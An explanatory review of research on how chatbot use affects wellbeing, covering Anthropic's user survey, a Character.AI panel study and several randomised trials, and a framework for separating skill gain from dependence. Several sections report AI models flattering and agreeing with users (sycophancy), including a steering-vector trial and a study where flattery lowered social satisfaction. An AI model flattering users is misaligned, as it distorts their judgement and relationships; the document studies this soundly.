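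About 70 percent of respondents said their lives were going well or very well. Anews' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026) notes that this is similar to results from surveys of the general public, though the questions and scales differed. Even if they had matched, the comparison would show little about Claude's effect, because people chose whether to use it.

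The amount of use was almost unrelated to wellbeing. On Claude's website, minutes spent, days active, number of conversations and time since joining showed no clear link with any of the four measures. With 2,192 people, a measured correlation of zero has a 95 percent interval of about −0.04 to 0.04, so the survey could have detected even a weak link across the whole group.

The study was much less able to detect harm among the heaviest users. Huxiu reports that neither the top 5 percent nor the top 1 percent had significantly lower wellbeing, but 1 percent of the sample is only about 22 people. With a group that small, the study could reliably detect only a difference of around 0.6 SD or more, which is far larger than the effects most chatbot trials look for.

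The logs also cover only personal Claude accounts, so someone who spends ten minutes a day with Claude and three hours with ChatGPT looks like a light AI user. And total hours count an hour spent planning a business the same as an hour spent avoiding one's family. If the planning helps people and the avoidance hurts them, total hours could be unrelated to wellbeing even though AI affects many people's lives.

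How deliberately people used AI was a better guide. Anthropic combined several questions, including whether people's use was a considered choice and whether they felt in control of it, into a score for "intentionality". People with higher scores reported higher wellbeing on all four measures. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that goes along with variation in the other:

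| Measure of wellbeing | Correlation with intentional use | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | 0.36 | 13% |
| Relationships | 0.29 | 8% |
| Capabilities | 0.21 | 4% |
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 | 3% |

The strongest link, between intentional use of AI and self-knowledge, may partly reflect similar questions. The self-knowledge questions were about whether people rely on their own judgement when making decisions, and the intentionality questions were about whether they use AI by considered choice. People who think of themselves as independent will tend to agree with both. Some people also rate themselves highly on everything, which could inflate all the links. When Anthropic allowed for this, the links with self-knowledge and relationships held up fairly well, but those with capabilities and life satisfaction weakened.

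Age may also contribute. The average intentionality score was 3.54 out of 5 among people aged 18 to 24 and 4.50 among those aged 65 or over, and younger participants reported lower wellbeing. Older people might be happier and more deliberate about technology for reasons unrelated to how AI affects them.

### The fall in how capable people felt

Between March and September, the average score for capabilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale, the same drop as if nine in every hundred people had each gone down by a full point. The other three measures didn't change significantly, which suggests that people hadn't simply started giving lower answers to everything.

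The fall was 0.27 points among people aged 18 to 24. According to Infobae's *Uno de cada cuatro jóvenes dice que hace algo peor* (2026), it was smaller in each older age group, and among people 35 and older it could have been due to chance.

Anthropic found no sign that young people who had increased their use of Claude lost the most confidence. If anything, they had become slightly more confident, although that result didn't survive the study's strictest statistical correction. This counts against the plausible explanation that young people were letting AI do their work and noticing the damage. The statement that lost most support was about gaining new skills and knowledge, so people may have felt that they were learning more slowly rather than getting worse. Many young people also start a course or a job in September, and being new at something can make them feel less capable. A comparison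 group of young people who didn't use Claude would have shown how much of the decline happens anyway.

The interviews make the capability score harder to interpret. Of 535 people who discussed their skills, 80 percent described improving a skill or learning a new one, 29 percent had handed a skill over to AI and 15 percent said that a skill had got worse. Reports of a skill getting worse were more common among people aged 18 to 24 (25 percent) than among those aged 45 or over (7 percent). The skills that people said had got worse included coding, writing, independent thinking, close reading and memory.

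People reported learning, delegating and losing the same skill. They mentioned writing code line by line 125 times. In 31 percent of these cases they had newly learned it, in 32 percent they had handed it to AI, and in 17 percent they were getting worse at it. Anthropic suggests that beginners were trying programming for the first time while experienced coders had stopped practising.

People who reported losing a skill did not rate their capabilities significantly lower than others rated theirs. Anthropic suggests they may now count what they can do with AI as part of what they can do. Huxiu reports that 69 percent of the descriptions of new skills involved relying on AI, compared with 39 percent for improved skills. Self-ratings could therefore stay high while people's unaided ability falls, and Anthropic did not test anyone's skills directly.

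Diario TI's *Anthropic* lists other limits that the company acknowledges. Anthropic wrote its own questions instead of using validated scales, so nobody knows how its scores compare with those in other studies. Everyone in the sample used Claude. The study had no outside review and came from the company that sells Claude, although Anthropic published the unflattering result about young people.

### Which came first?

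Perlis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, published in JAMA Network Open, and found that those who used generative AI every day reported more symptoms of depression. AI use may cause depression, but depressed people may also turn to chatbots because they can talk to one at any hour without wearing anyone out (reverse causation). Or a third factor may explain both. For example, someone who has just lost her job may be miserable and also need help with application letters.

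Even a sample of 20,000 can't settle which explanation is right, because all three predict a link.

Anthropic also found correlations that could have more than one explanation. People who rated their capabilities highly tended to use Claude more for work and to hand it whole tasks. Claude may have made them feel capable by letting them take on bigger projects, or they may have taken on those projects because they were already confident. Among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, those who used it more were slightly more satisfied with their lives. Income could explain this, since people with high incomes may find it easier to afford the tool and to be satisfied with life.

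Surveying the same people twice helps separate cause from effect, because later events can't cause earlier ones. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented friends, mentors, therapists and romantic partners. About a year later, they surveyed 439 of them again, including 108 who had stopped using the site. They asked how far chatbots had become part of participants' daily lives, and how much participants used them for company and confided in them. They measured wellbeing with an established questionnaire, the Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving.

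Sustained use was associated with lower wellbeing. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict wellbeing a year later, after the researchers controlled for initial wellbeing and later use. They multiplied the association between early and later use by the association between later use and wellbeing, and estimated an indirect association of −0.03 SD for intensity of use. If this association were causal, someone whose initial use was one SD above average would end up with wellbeing 0.03 SD lower through the effect on later use. Few trials could detect such a small change.

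Zhang and colleagues think that chatbots take users' time away from other people. In the second survey, heavier users spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower wellbeing. But that survey measured chatbot use, time with others and wellbeing all at once, so it can't show which changed first. Suppose a man's closest friend moves away ten months into the study. By the second survey, he is seeing fewer people, talking to Character.AI more and feeling worse. He would give the same answers if he had started using the chatbot more and seen less of his friend as a result. Knowing how he felt a year earlier doesn't show which happened.

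The panel results are also a reason to be wary of treating continued use as a sign of benefit. People who used Character.AI more intensively at the start were much more likely to be using it a year later, but lasting heavy use was associated with slightly lower wellbeing. A company that judged its success by who stayed would count these people among its most satisfied customers. But lonely people may have stayed because the chatbot was making a hard year easier.

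Anthropic found almost no link between Claude use and wellbeing, while Zhang and colleagues found a small negative link for Character.AI. Both findings could be right, because time spent on the two may be very different. People use Claude heavily for software and other work, and Character.AI largely for companionship.

### People who never joined, and people who left

Surveys of a product's users leave out people who tried it, disliked it and stopped using it. If Claude had made some people's lives worse and they had stopped using it before March, they would not have been in Anthropic's sample. This selection effect can make a product look harmless even if it has hurt many of the people who tried it. Anthropic's participants were also paid volunteers, and were disproportionately heavy users and paying subscribers.

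Studies lose more people after they begin. Only 28 percent of Anthropic's original participants completed the September survey, and those who had cut down on Claude were more likely to drop out. Suppose half the original group felt as capable as before, while the other half felt 0.4 points less capable and used Claude less. The true average fall would be 0.2 points. But if 40 percent of the first half and only 16 percent of the second half answered in September, the response rate would be 28 percent and the measured fall would be just 0.11 points.

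The study could instead overstate the fall if people cut down because they had found absorbing new jobs that left them no time for surveys. Zhang and colleagues kept 37 percent of their sample and adjusted their analysis of later use to account for who had come back. These adjustments can help, but they depend on assumptions about what happened to people after the researchers lost touch with them.

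MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026) took the most direct approach, asking 1,025 Americans how AI influences them. Of these, 79 percent reported a positive influence on their life overall, 67 percent on their personal life and 64 percent on their work. About 4 percent reported a negative influence in each case. If the sample was random, the margin of error on the 79 percent is about 2.5 points, so most Americans would almost certainly say that AI has a positive influence on their life overall.

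To answer accurately, though, each person has to compare her life with the life she would have had without AI. METR's developers couldn't make this comparison accurately even for an afternoon's work, and it must be much harder for gradual changes, such as those in friendships.

### What these data are good for

Usage records are much better than trials at finding rare events. At the rate Sharma and colleagues found, a trial in which 3,000 people each had ten conversations would contain about 23 with severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality, while their sample would contain about 1,100. That is enough cases to show what they have in common, and the researchers found that the potential for disempowerment rose with signs that a user was vulnerable or dependent on the chatbot. Developers can act on this before anyone has measured the resulting harm, because few people would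 defend a chatbot that confirms delusions.

Records can also show whether a model's behaviour is changing. In the spring, Anthropic found clearly flattering replies in 8 percent of women's conversations and 2.6 percent of men's. By September, the figures were 1 percent and 0.5 percent, a fall the company attributes partly to its work on reducing flattery. Much of the original gap came from differences in what people talked about. When Anthropic compared individual users and accounted for the type of conversation, the gap shrank from 6.1 points to 2.3. The raw figures alone would therefore have exaggerated how differently Claude treated men and women who asked for the same thing.

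Surveys can help researchers decide what to test, and on whom. Anthropic is preparing a study of young adults that will include people who don't use Claude. Anthropic's interviews also suggest testing whether people turn to AI instead of each other for help. Of 578 people who discussed their relationships, 48 percent thought AI had made no difference to them, but 7 percent had begun turning to AI instead of asking other people for help. Those who noticed no difference could be mistaken, because *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT users felt less lonely after two weeks without AI, even though most used it mainly to get things done.

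An experiment could also test the link between intentional use and wellbeing. Anthropic is trying out a feature that lets people tell Claude how they want to use it and has Claude remember their answer. If the company offered the feature to randomly chosen users and later surveyed everyone, including those who ignored it or stopped using Claude, it could find out whether helping people use AI more deliberately improves their lives.

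## What happens to wellbeing when people are given an AI system or made to stop?

Surveys of people who already use a chatbot can't show whether it made them lonely or whether they were lonely first. Several teams have now run randomised trials to find out. Some trials gave people a chatbot and varied how it behaved. One paid regular users to stop. Two others tested apps designed to improve mental health. The results seem to conflict because the trials didn't all compare AI use with the same thing. The comparison might be a different chatbot, a shorter break from AI or a place on a waiting list.

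### A month of ChatGPT for everyone

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which differed in how people talked to ChatGPT (by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive voice) and what they discussed (personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked).

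On average, people were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but spent slightly less time with others. Since every group used ChatGPT, the study can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both.

The trial is better suited to comparing versions of the chatbot. For the same amount of daily use, people who used either voice version ended up less lonely than people who typed, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a 1-to-4 scale (about 0.05 SD). They were also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, by 0.07 to 0.11 points on a 1-to-5 scale.

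Holding daily use constant creates a problem, though. People spoke to the expressive voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, while people in the text groups typed for 4.4. Matching people at six minutes a day therefore compares typical voice users with keener-than-average text users, which brings back some of the self-selection that random assignment had removed. The researchers also first measured dependence after a week of use, so their baseline includes any dependence that formed during that week.

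People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot. The researchers didn't assign how long each person used it, so this finding is no stronger than the survey evidence. Participants also averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for two hours every night.

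### Varying one trait by degree

Fang's team changed several things at once, because the expressive voice differed from the neutral one in both tone and content. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, tried to change a single trait in measured amounts. The trait was "relationship-seeking", which means behaving like someone who wants to be your friend. A relationship-seeking model jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, and shares more about itself over time.

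The simplest way to make a model friendlier is to instruct it to be friendly. But users can then ask it to behave differently, and "quite friendly" is not a precise amount. Kirk and colleagues changed the model's internal calculations instead. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. The team assembled about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a detached one. They used these to train another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding it to the activations at one layer made the friendly replies more likely, and subtracting it made the detached replies more likely:

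new activations = old activations + (λ × steering vector)

Here λ is the dose. At 1 the model gets the full vector, at 0 it behaves as usual, and at −1 the vector pushes it towards detachment. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The method requires access to a model's internals, so the trial used Llama 3.1 70B, which anyone can download.

Before the main trial, 297 people rated conversations with the model at different doses. As the dose rose, they rated the model as steadily more relationship-seeking and barely less coherent. When simulated users asked it partway through a conversation to act more like a friend or more like a tool, its relationship-seeking score moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about 4 points for models that had only written instructions.

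Higher doses of the vector also made the model more sycophantic (more inclined to agree with and flatter the user). Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37 percent at a dose of −1.5 to 89 percent at a dose of 1.5, though the trial used a slightly narrower range of doses. Some of the apparent effect of friendliness may therefore be an effect of flattery.

### Liking and wanting

For the main trial, the team recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person's dose, conversation topic (personal and emotional matters, or UK policy), and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

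They were testing an idea from addiction research, which distinguishes liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys. To measure liking, the researchers asked people after each conversation to rate how likeable and how engaging the model had been, from 0 to 100. Their main measure of wanting was a weekly question about how sad people felt that the week's conversations were over.

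In the first session, people rated the friendly models (those with a dose above zero) 11 points more engaging than the detached ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. About half of the narrowing came from lower ratings of the friendly models and half from higher ratings of the detached ones. Helpfulness ratings barely differed throughout. A developer who chose a model based on first conversations, as developers often do when they train on people's preferences, would overestimate how much users would enjoy a friendly one a month later.

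Users' desire for the AI didn't fade in the same way. Over the month, users of friendly models were 6 points sadder than users of detached models when each week's conversations ended, and this gap grew slightly. By the end, they were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek companionship from AI in future. Users felt less understood by the model as the month went on, and this decline was faster with friendly models.

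The effects were strongest at a dose of 0.5 because many people found the model off-putting at full strength. The team also scored 100 other models on the same scale, and the typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.28, closer to 0.5 than to zero.

The rise in sadness came mostly in the final week, when everyone was about to lose the model. This isn't necessarily a sign of harm, since people are also sorry when a good holiday ends. The measurements stop on the last day, so they don't show whether anyone still missed the model a week later. Participants could also spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44 percent did. This share did not differ clearly between friendly and detached models, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

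Kirk and colleagues also found that 23 percent of people came to want the model more while liking it less, a pattern they describe as a signal of dependency forming. But 25 percent would show this pattern by chance if wanting and liking were unrelated and each equally likely to rise or fall. The difference between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a friendly model instead of a detached one, about one more showed the pattern. When the friendly model also discussed personal matters instead of politics, it was one more in every 11.

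### No change in emotional health, but compared with what?

The participants filled in four questionnaires, including the WHO-5, before and after the month, and the researchers combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. The difference in emotional health between people given friendly models and people given detached ones was 0.00 SD (95 percent interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health was 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10). People felt slightly better right after talking to a friendly model, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this effect shrank over the weeks.

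The interval for the difference in emotional health between users of the two kinds of chatbot is narrow enough to rule out effects that most trials would miss. Both groups talked to an AI every weekday, so emotional health could have improved or worsened in both without the comparison showing it.

The subject of conversation mattered more than the model's friendliness. After a month, people who discussed personal matters had emotional health 0.06 SD lower than people who discussed policy. To check whether the personal conversations had done harm, the researchers compared both groups with 1,506 people in a separate study, who had talked to the model in a single session and answered the same questionnaires about a month later. The personal group was doing about as well as these people, and the policy group was doing better. This suggests that the personal conversations did not harm people's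 emotional health, but did not improve it either.

That conclusion is tentative because people weren't randomly assigned to one study or the other. The paper also reports a benefit of 0.09 SD from political conversation, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.25. That interval isn't centred on 0.09, so one of these numbers is probably a misprint.

Giving the model a memory made no difference to emotional or social health. In *Tailored to you*, a closer study of memory, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people seek relationship advice from a model once a day for five days. The model remembered earlier conversations, had a profile of the user from a survey, or had neither. How close people felt to the model, and how useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. But the study had no group without AI, so its estimate of the effect of repeated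 use is only a before-and-after comparison.

### Flattery and other people

Kirk's vector mixed friendliness with flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested flattery by itself. In the longest of its five studies, 1,364 US adults were assigned a model that agreed with them, a neutral model, a model that challenged them, or no AI for three weeks. Those with a model had 12 conversations about personal situations in which they might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

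People with the flattering model rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral model, a difference of 0.20 SD. The flattering-model group spent as much time with others as before, so the change seems to be in how they felt about that time.

Ibrahim and colleagues think being understood without effort raises the standard by which people judge their friends. Participants felt better understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points in the neutral group but only 0.13 points in the flattered group. The smaller gap statistically accounts for about 41 percent of the drop in satisfaction. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign people to feel understood, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the drop itself.

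Someone whose standards rise may rate her own skill lower even though it hasn't changed. Friendship is different, because enjoying your friends is part of what makes them good for you. Someone who comes to find her friends less satisfying has lost something, even if they haven't changed.

The finding needs some caution because the researchers had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, not a main outcome. Three of their four main outcomes showed no clear difference between flattering and neutral models: feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility, and rating oneself above average. On the fourth, people with the flattering model were 0.19 SD closer to preferring AI to friends and family for personal advice. Emotional wellbeing was much the same whichever model people had.

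The trial also does not show that talking to AI makes people less satisfied with their friends than not talking to it. The drop in satisfaction is relative to the neutral model, and the people without AI answered only the first and last surveys. The neutral model was also unusual, because language models tend to flatter by default and the researchers ran its replies through a second step to remove validating language.

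In another of the studies, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Offering users a choice of personality would therefore not protect them from flattery.

### Taking AI away

None of these trials shows what life would be like without AI. Zhao and colleagues came closer in a trial that ran between May and July 2026. They asked 625 Americans who had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to stop using AI assistants, half of them for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

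Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The p-value of 0.028 implies a 95 percent interval from about 0.01 to 0.19. The two-week group also met people in person more often (by 0.18 SD) and felt more supported (by 0.10 SD). They worked about as many hours as the one-day group, though the trial didn't measure how much they got done.

Participants' emotional state and broader wellbeing did not change significantly. The researchers designed the trial to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, so they could have missed smaller changes.

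Loneliness probably fell partly because people asked each other for help. In written answers, 7.7 percent of the two-week group described asking other people for something they would have asked an AI for, such as a recipe or ideas for work. Another 9.2 percent mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions, which might have come from giving up any app. Most people didn't report a better social life, and 42 percent noticed little or no change.

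Payment could have affected the results. The trial accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which left out those who value it most. The two-week group earned $80 for complying, while the one-day group earned $5.71. The extra $74 could have improved wellbeing by itself, for example by paying for a few evenings out, and it gave people a reason to hide lapses. Of those who finished the two weeks, 81 percent complied fully. Lapses would tend to make the measured effect smaller than the effect of a complete break.

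Surprisingly, 26 percent of the one-day group failed to complete the final survey, compared with 14 percent of the two-week group, perhaps because the two-week group had more money at stake. If the loneliest people in the one-day group dropped out, those who remained would look less lonely than the full group, and the trial would understate the benefit of stopping. It would overstate the benefit if sociable people dropped out because they were busy. The researchers adjusted for missing answers, but that can't show which of these happened.

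The self-reported results could be biased because people knew how long they had stopped using AI and may have guessed what the researchers expected. To reduce this bias, the researchers asked the comparison group to stop for a day, so that everybody was in a study about giving up AI. People didn't report better moods, which is some evidence that they weren't trying to please the researchers. The registered plan was to analyse only the first and last surveys. The researchers instead analysed all the surveys together, but they report that the planned method gave similar results.

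Two weeks after the break ended, loneliness was 0.16 SD lower in the two-week group than in the other group. This isn't good evidence that the benefit had grown, because only 442 people answered this survey and the earlier figure falls well within the interval of about 0.03 to 0.30 SD. The two-week group also said they were still using AI less, although ChatGPT's own records showed no clear difference between the groups. The lower loneliness may therefore be a lasting effect of the break or a result of continued lower use.

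### Why stopping is not the reverse of starting

The trial does not show that ChatGPT had made its users 0.10 SD lonelier, because stopping can have a different effect from having started. Suppose a man used to phone his sister whenever he wanted a recipe. He starts asking ChatGPT instead, and over the next two years the calls become rarer. A trial that gave him ChatGPT for four weeks would miss nearly all of this change. A trial that took it away would not measure that change either, since he might phone her the same evening, or they might have drifted apart so that he no longer felt able to call.

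A short break also differs from a life without AI. People who know they will have ChatGPT back in two weeks can put off the tasks they find hardest without it. Their colleagues keep using AI, so the people taking the break don't experience an office where everyone asks each other for help instead. The break itself may also be refreshing for a while.

One result does fit the idea that habits build up slowly. Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while daily minutes of use made no difference. But people who joined early may differ from later users in other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

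The trial provides good evidence of how a two-week break affects regular users who would accept $40 a week to take one, which is useful to anyone considering a break. It can't show whether those users would have been better off if they had never started.

### Apps built to help

The trials so far tested general models, or versions that researchers had altered to study a risk. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, an app designed to improve wellbeing. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks how the user is feeling, talks it through and suggests an activity, such as complimenting someone or walking in nature.

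The researchers randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to get the app for six weeks or join a waiting list. They asked the students with the app to use it at least two days a week, and 43 percent reported doing so throughout. By the sixth week, students with the app scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on positive feelings than those on the waiting list. They also did somewhat better on loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and flourishing. The app had no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

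Over the term, flourishing and mindfulness held steady among students with the app and declined among those without it. Without the comparison group, the app would have appeared to have no effect on either.

Most of these results are fragile. Cachia and colleagues tested whether the groups diverged over time on eleven outcomes, and several of the p-values fell between 0.03 and 0.05. The strictest common correction for multiple tests divides 0.05 by the number of tests, giving a threshold of about 0.0045, and none of the eleven results would meet it. That correction is too strict here because the outcomes overlap, but failing it is still a reason to wait for a second trial. Two of the authors work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and owns shares. Researchers without these ties recruited the students and collected the data.

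Therabot is a Dartmouth College chatbot for people who are already ill. Heinz and colleagues used Meta advertisements to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned them to Therabot or a waiting list, according to C4TBH's research brief *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot reduced symptoms of all three conditions more than waiting did.

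According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), users said they could trust Therabot and communicate with it about as well as with a mental health professional. No group in the trial saw a therapist, so these impressions don't show that Therabot works as well as one.

### What a waiting list can show

A trial with a waiting list can show whether people who are offered a product end up better off than if they had carried on as they were. That may be what a university needs to know when deciding whether to give its students an app. Like any comparison group, the waiting list also accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, such as people recovering after seeking help at their worst.

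A trial that compares an app with a waiting list can't show which part of the product helped. People who get the app also get attention, reminders, a reason to reflect on their week and the expectation of feeling better. People on the waiting list get none of these, and they may put off looking for other help because their turn is coming, which would make the app seem more effective than it is.

An active comparison addresses this by giving the other group something similar. Suppose students with an app gain 5 points on a wellbeing scale, students on a waiting list gain 2, and students with a paper diary and the same reminders gain 4. The app's benefit is 3 points compared with the waiting list, but only 1 point compared with the diary.

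The choice of comparison also mattered in Kirk's research. A month of personal conversations seemed harmless compared with a single session, but slightly harmful compared with a month of policy debate.

According to The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental health research, Heinz's team gave three reasons for Therabot's success: it draws on established psychotherapy, people could use it whenever they needed it, and it could hold an open-ended conversation. All three are plausible, but people on the waiting list had none of these things, so the trial can't show which of them mattered. A sympathetic chatbot with no therapeutic design, or a self-help book, might have done nearly as well. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge the same limit and want future trials to include active comparisons.

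### Do these benefits carry over to general assistants?

Therabot's results are weak evidence about how a general chatbot affects someone who confides in it. Heinz and colleagues say in the Psychiatric News article that nobody has trained or evaluated companion chatbots to treat clinical symptoms. The participants also differed from most chatbot users. Someone with major depression has much more room to improve than someone who wants help with a difficult email.

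Flourish is a closer comparison because it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model used in Fang's and Ibrahim's trials, and a smaller version of it. In Ibrahim's trial, a version instructed to agree with people lowered their satisfaction with social contact relative to a neutral version. In the Flourish trial, an app that used the model to send students towards other people reduced loneliness relative to a waiting list. The control groups differ too much to compare the two effects directly, but the results make it hard to call the underlying model good or bad for people, because much depends on what a company builds around it.

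An ordinary assistant has no particular reason to suggest that users talk to a friend. Zhao and colleagues think it may increase loneliness because users who get a good answer may not need to ask anyone else. Flourish's benefits could carry over to a general assistant that also suggested talking to a friend, but users who came for a recipe might find the suggestion annoying and ignore it.

### Comparing products, users and lengths of use

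The Therabot trial measured symptoms in people who were ill or at high risk, so it doesn't belong in the same table as the others.

| Trial | Participants | Length | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | 4 weeks | ChatGPT by text | Voice users less lonely by about 0.05 SD, for equal use |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | 4 weeks | Detached versions of the model | No difference in emotional health; more attachment to friendly models |
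| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 US adults | 3 weeks | A neutral model | Satisfaction with social contact 0.20 SD lower with flattery |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 US ChatGPT users | 2 weeks | Stopping for one day | Loneliness 0.10 SD lower after stopping |
| Cachia and colleagues | 486 US students | 6 weeks | A waiting list | Positive feelings 0.33 SD higher with the app |

The product with the largest benefit in the table was built to help, but it was also tested against the comparison that is easiest to beat. In the trials of general chatbots, scores for mood and overall wellbeing hardly changed, but two trials found changes in how people felt about their social lives. A researcher using only the WHO-5 would probably have missed both findings.

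Trials so far have found little sign that some adults are much more affected than others. Flattery did not have larger effects on people with weaker social ties, and the Flourish app worked about equally well regardless of students' initial mental health. But a trial needs far more people to compare such groups than to find an average effect, and these trials were too small to detect modest differences. They all studied adults, mostly volunteers well enough to complete regular surveys, so they can't rule out serious harm to children or to a small number of vulnerable people.

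Length of use matters for some outcomes. A single session with Kirk's friendly model had no effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later, whereas a month of conversations increased it. How engaging people found the model at first was also a poor guide to how engaging they found it in the twentieth session. Yet none of the trials in the table lasted longer than six weeks.

Zhang and colleagues' study of Character.AI users lasted about a year and linked sustained use to lower wellbeing, even among people who had kept using chatbots. The length of use, the kind of product or the people who chose it could explain why this result differs from those of the short trials.

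## How can greater capability be told apart from dependence?

A woman may be happy with a chatbot because it has made her better at her job, or because it now does the job for her. A wellbeing questionnaire might give the same score in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to test what people can do with and without the AI system.

### Three scores

Suppose trainee bookkeepers take a test on correcting a set of accounts, and their average score is 50 out of 100. Chance then decides how each of them practises for three months: with a tool that gives answers, with a tutoring tool that gives hints, or without AI. At the end, researchers need three average scores to judge each tool:

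- A is assisted performance, or how well its users do with the tool.
- U is unassisted performance, or how well the same people do without it.
- C is the unassisted performance of the comparison group, who practised without AI.

| | Answer-giving tool | Tutoring tool |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 80 |
| U | 52 | 66 |
| C | 60 | 60 |
| A − C, the gain while help is available | +25 | +20 |
| U − C, the effect on people's own skill | −8 | +6 |
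| A − U, the loss if help disappears | 33 | 14 |

*Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) draws much the same distinction, between effects with a technology, which occur while a person is using it, and effects of it, which remain afterward. For example, if a pianist who has practiced with a metronome still keeps better time after switching it off, that is an effect of the metronome.

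The gap between A and U is a poor measure of lost skill, because it also grows when a tool becomes more useful. If a better tutoring tool gave A = 99 and U = 66, its users would score 33 points lower without it, the same drop as for users of the answer-giving tool. But they would still be better bookkeepers than the comparison group.

The tutoring tool's figure of 66 is encouraging. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), chatbots that hold back answers can prevent people from doing worse later when they work unaided, but earlier work had not shown that these chatbots improve unaided performance more than practising without AI does.

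### What a before-and-after study would miss

Users of the answer-giving tool raised their unassisted scores from 50 to 52. Someone who tested only these users would report a small improvement. Their employer, who sees only the work they do with the tool, would think they had improved by 35 points. Based on the comparison group, they would have reached 60 with ordinary practice, so using the tool left them 8 points lower. This is skill erosion, which means that unassisted performance ends up lower than it would have been without the AI system.

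The comparison score, C, must come from people similar to the tool's users. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking an AI for help, then alone again. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Those who had asked also solved an average of 0.22 fewer items a minute in that phase than they had with AI. But participants chose whether to ask, and people who found the puzzles hard may have asked more often.

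Researchers also have to decide whether to compare groups after the same amount of work or the same amount of time. Comparing trainees who have completed the same number of accounts isolates the effect of the help. If the answer-giving tool lets trainees finish a day's accounts by lunchtime, comparing groups after three months also includes the effect of whatever they did with their free afternoons. An employer will probably care more about the comparison after three months.

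### How often would the tool have to be available?

The answer-giving tool's users do much better than the comparison group when they have it and somewhat worse when they don't. If it is available for a share p of the time, their average score matches the comparison group's when:

85p + 52(1 − p) = 60

This gives p = 8/33, or about 24 percent. An office worker can use a chatbot far more often than that, so the answer-giving tool seems worth using. But users of the tutoring tool would do better on average than users of the answer-giving tool unless both tools were available more than about 74 percent of the time.

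The calculation assumes that the tool fails at random, but it may fail at the worst moment, such as the end of the month, when every firm is closing its accounts. It also lets a very good day offset a very bad one. If a bookkeeper needs a score of 55 to avoid serious mistakes, the comparison group's average score is high enough every day, while the average for the tool's users is too low whenever the tool is down.

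Skill may also keep changing after three months. If U fell to 40 over the next year while C rose to 65, the tool would have to be available 56 percent of the time.

The sum also leaves out the option of learning first and using the tool later. Researchers could find out how well this works by retesting the comparison group at the end with the answer-giving tool. If the group scored 88, practising without AI would have left them better off both with the tool and without it. The retest would take little extra effort because the group has already assembled for a test.

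### Glasses, calculators and Otto's notebook

Some dependence is harmless. A short-sighted man may be unable to drive without his glasses, so A − U is very large. But wearing them hasn't made his eyesight worse, so U − C is about zero. He can also keep a spare pair in the car.

Calculators are a harder case, because someone who always uses one may become slower at long division. Few adults mind, since a calculator is cheap, almost always available and almost never wrong. A chatbot is wrong more often, and its mistakes can look just like its correct answers. The company that runs it can also change it, raise the price or withdraw it.

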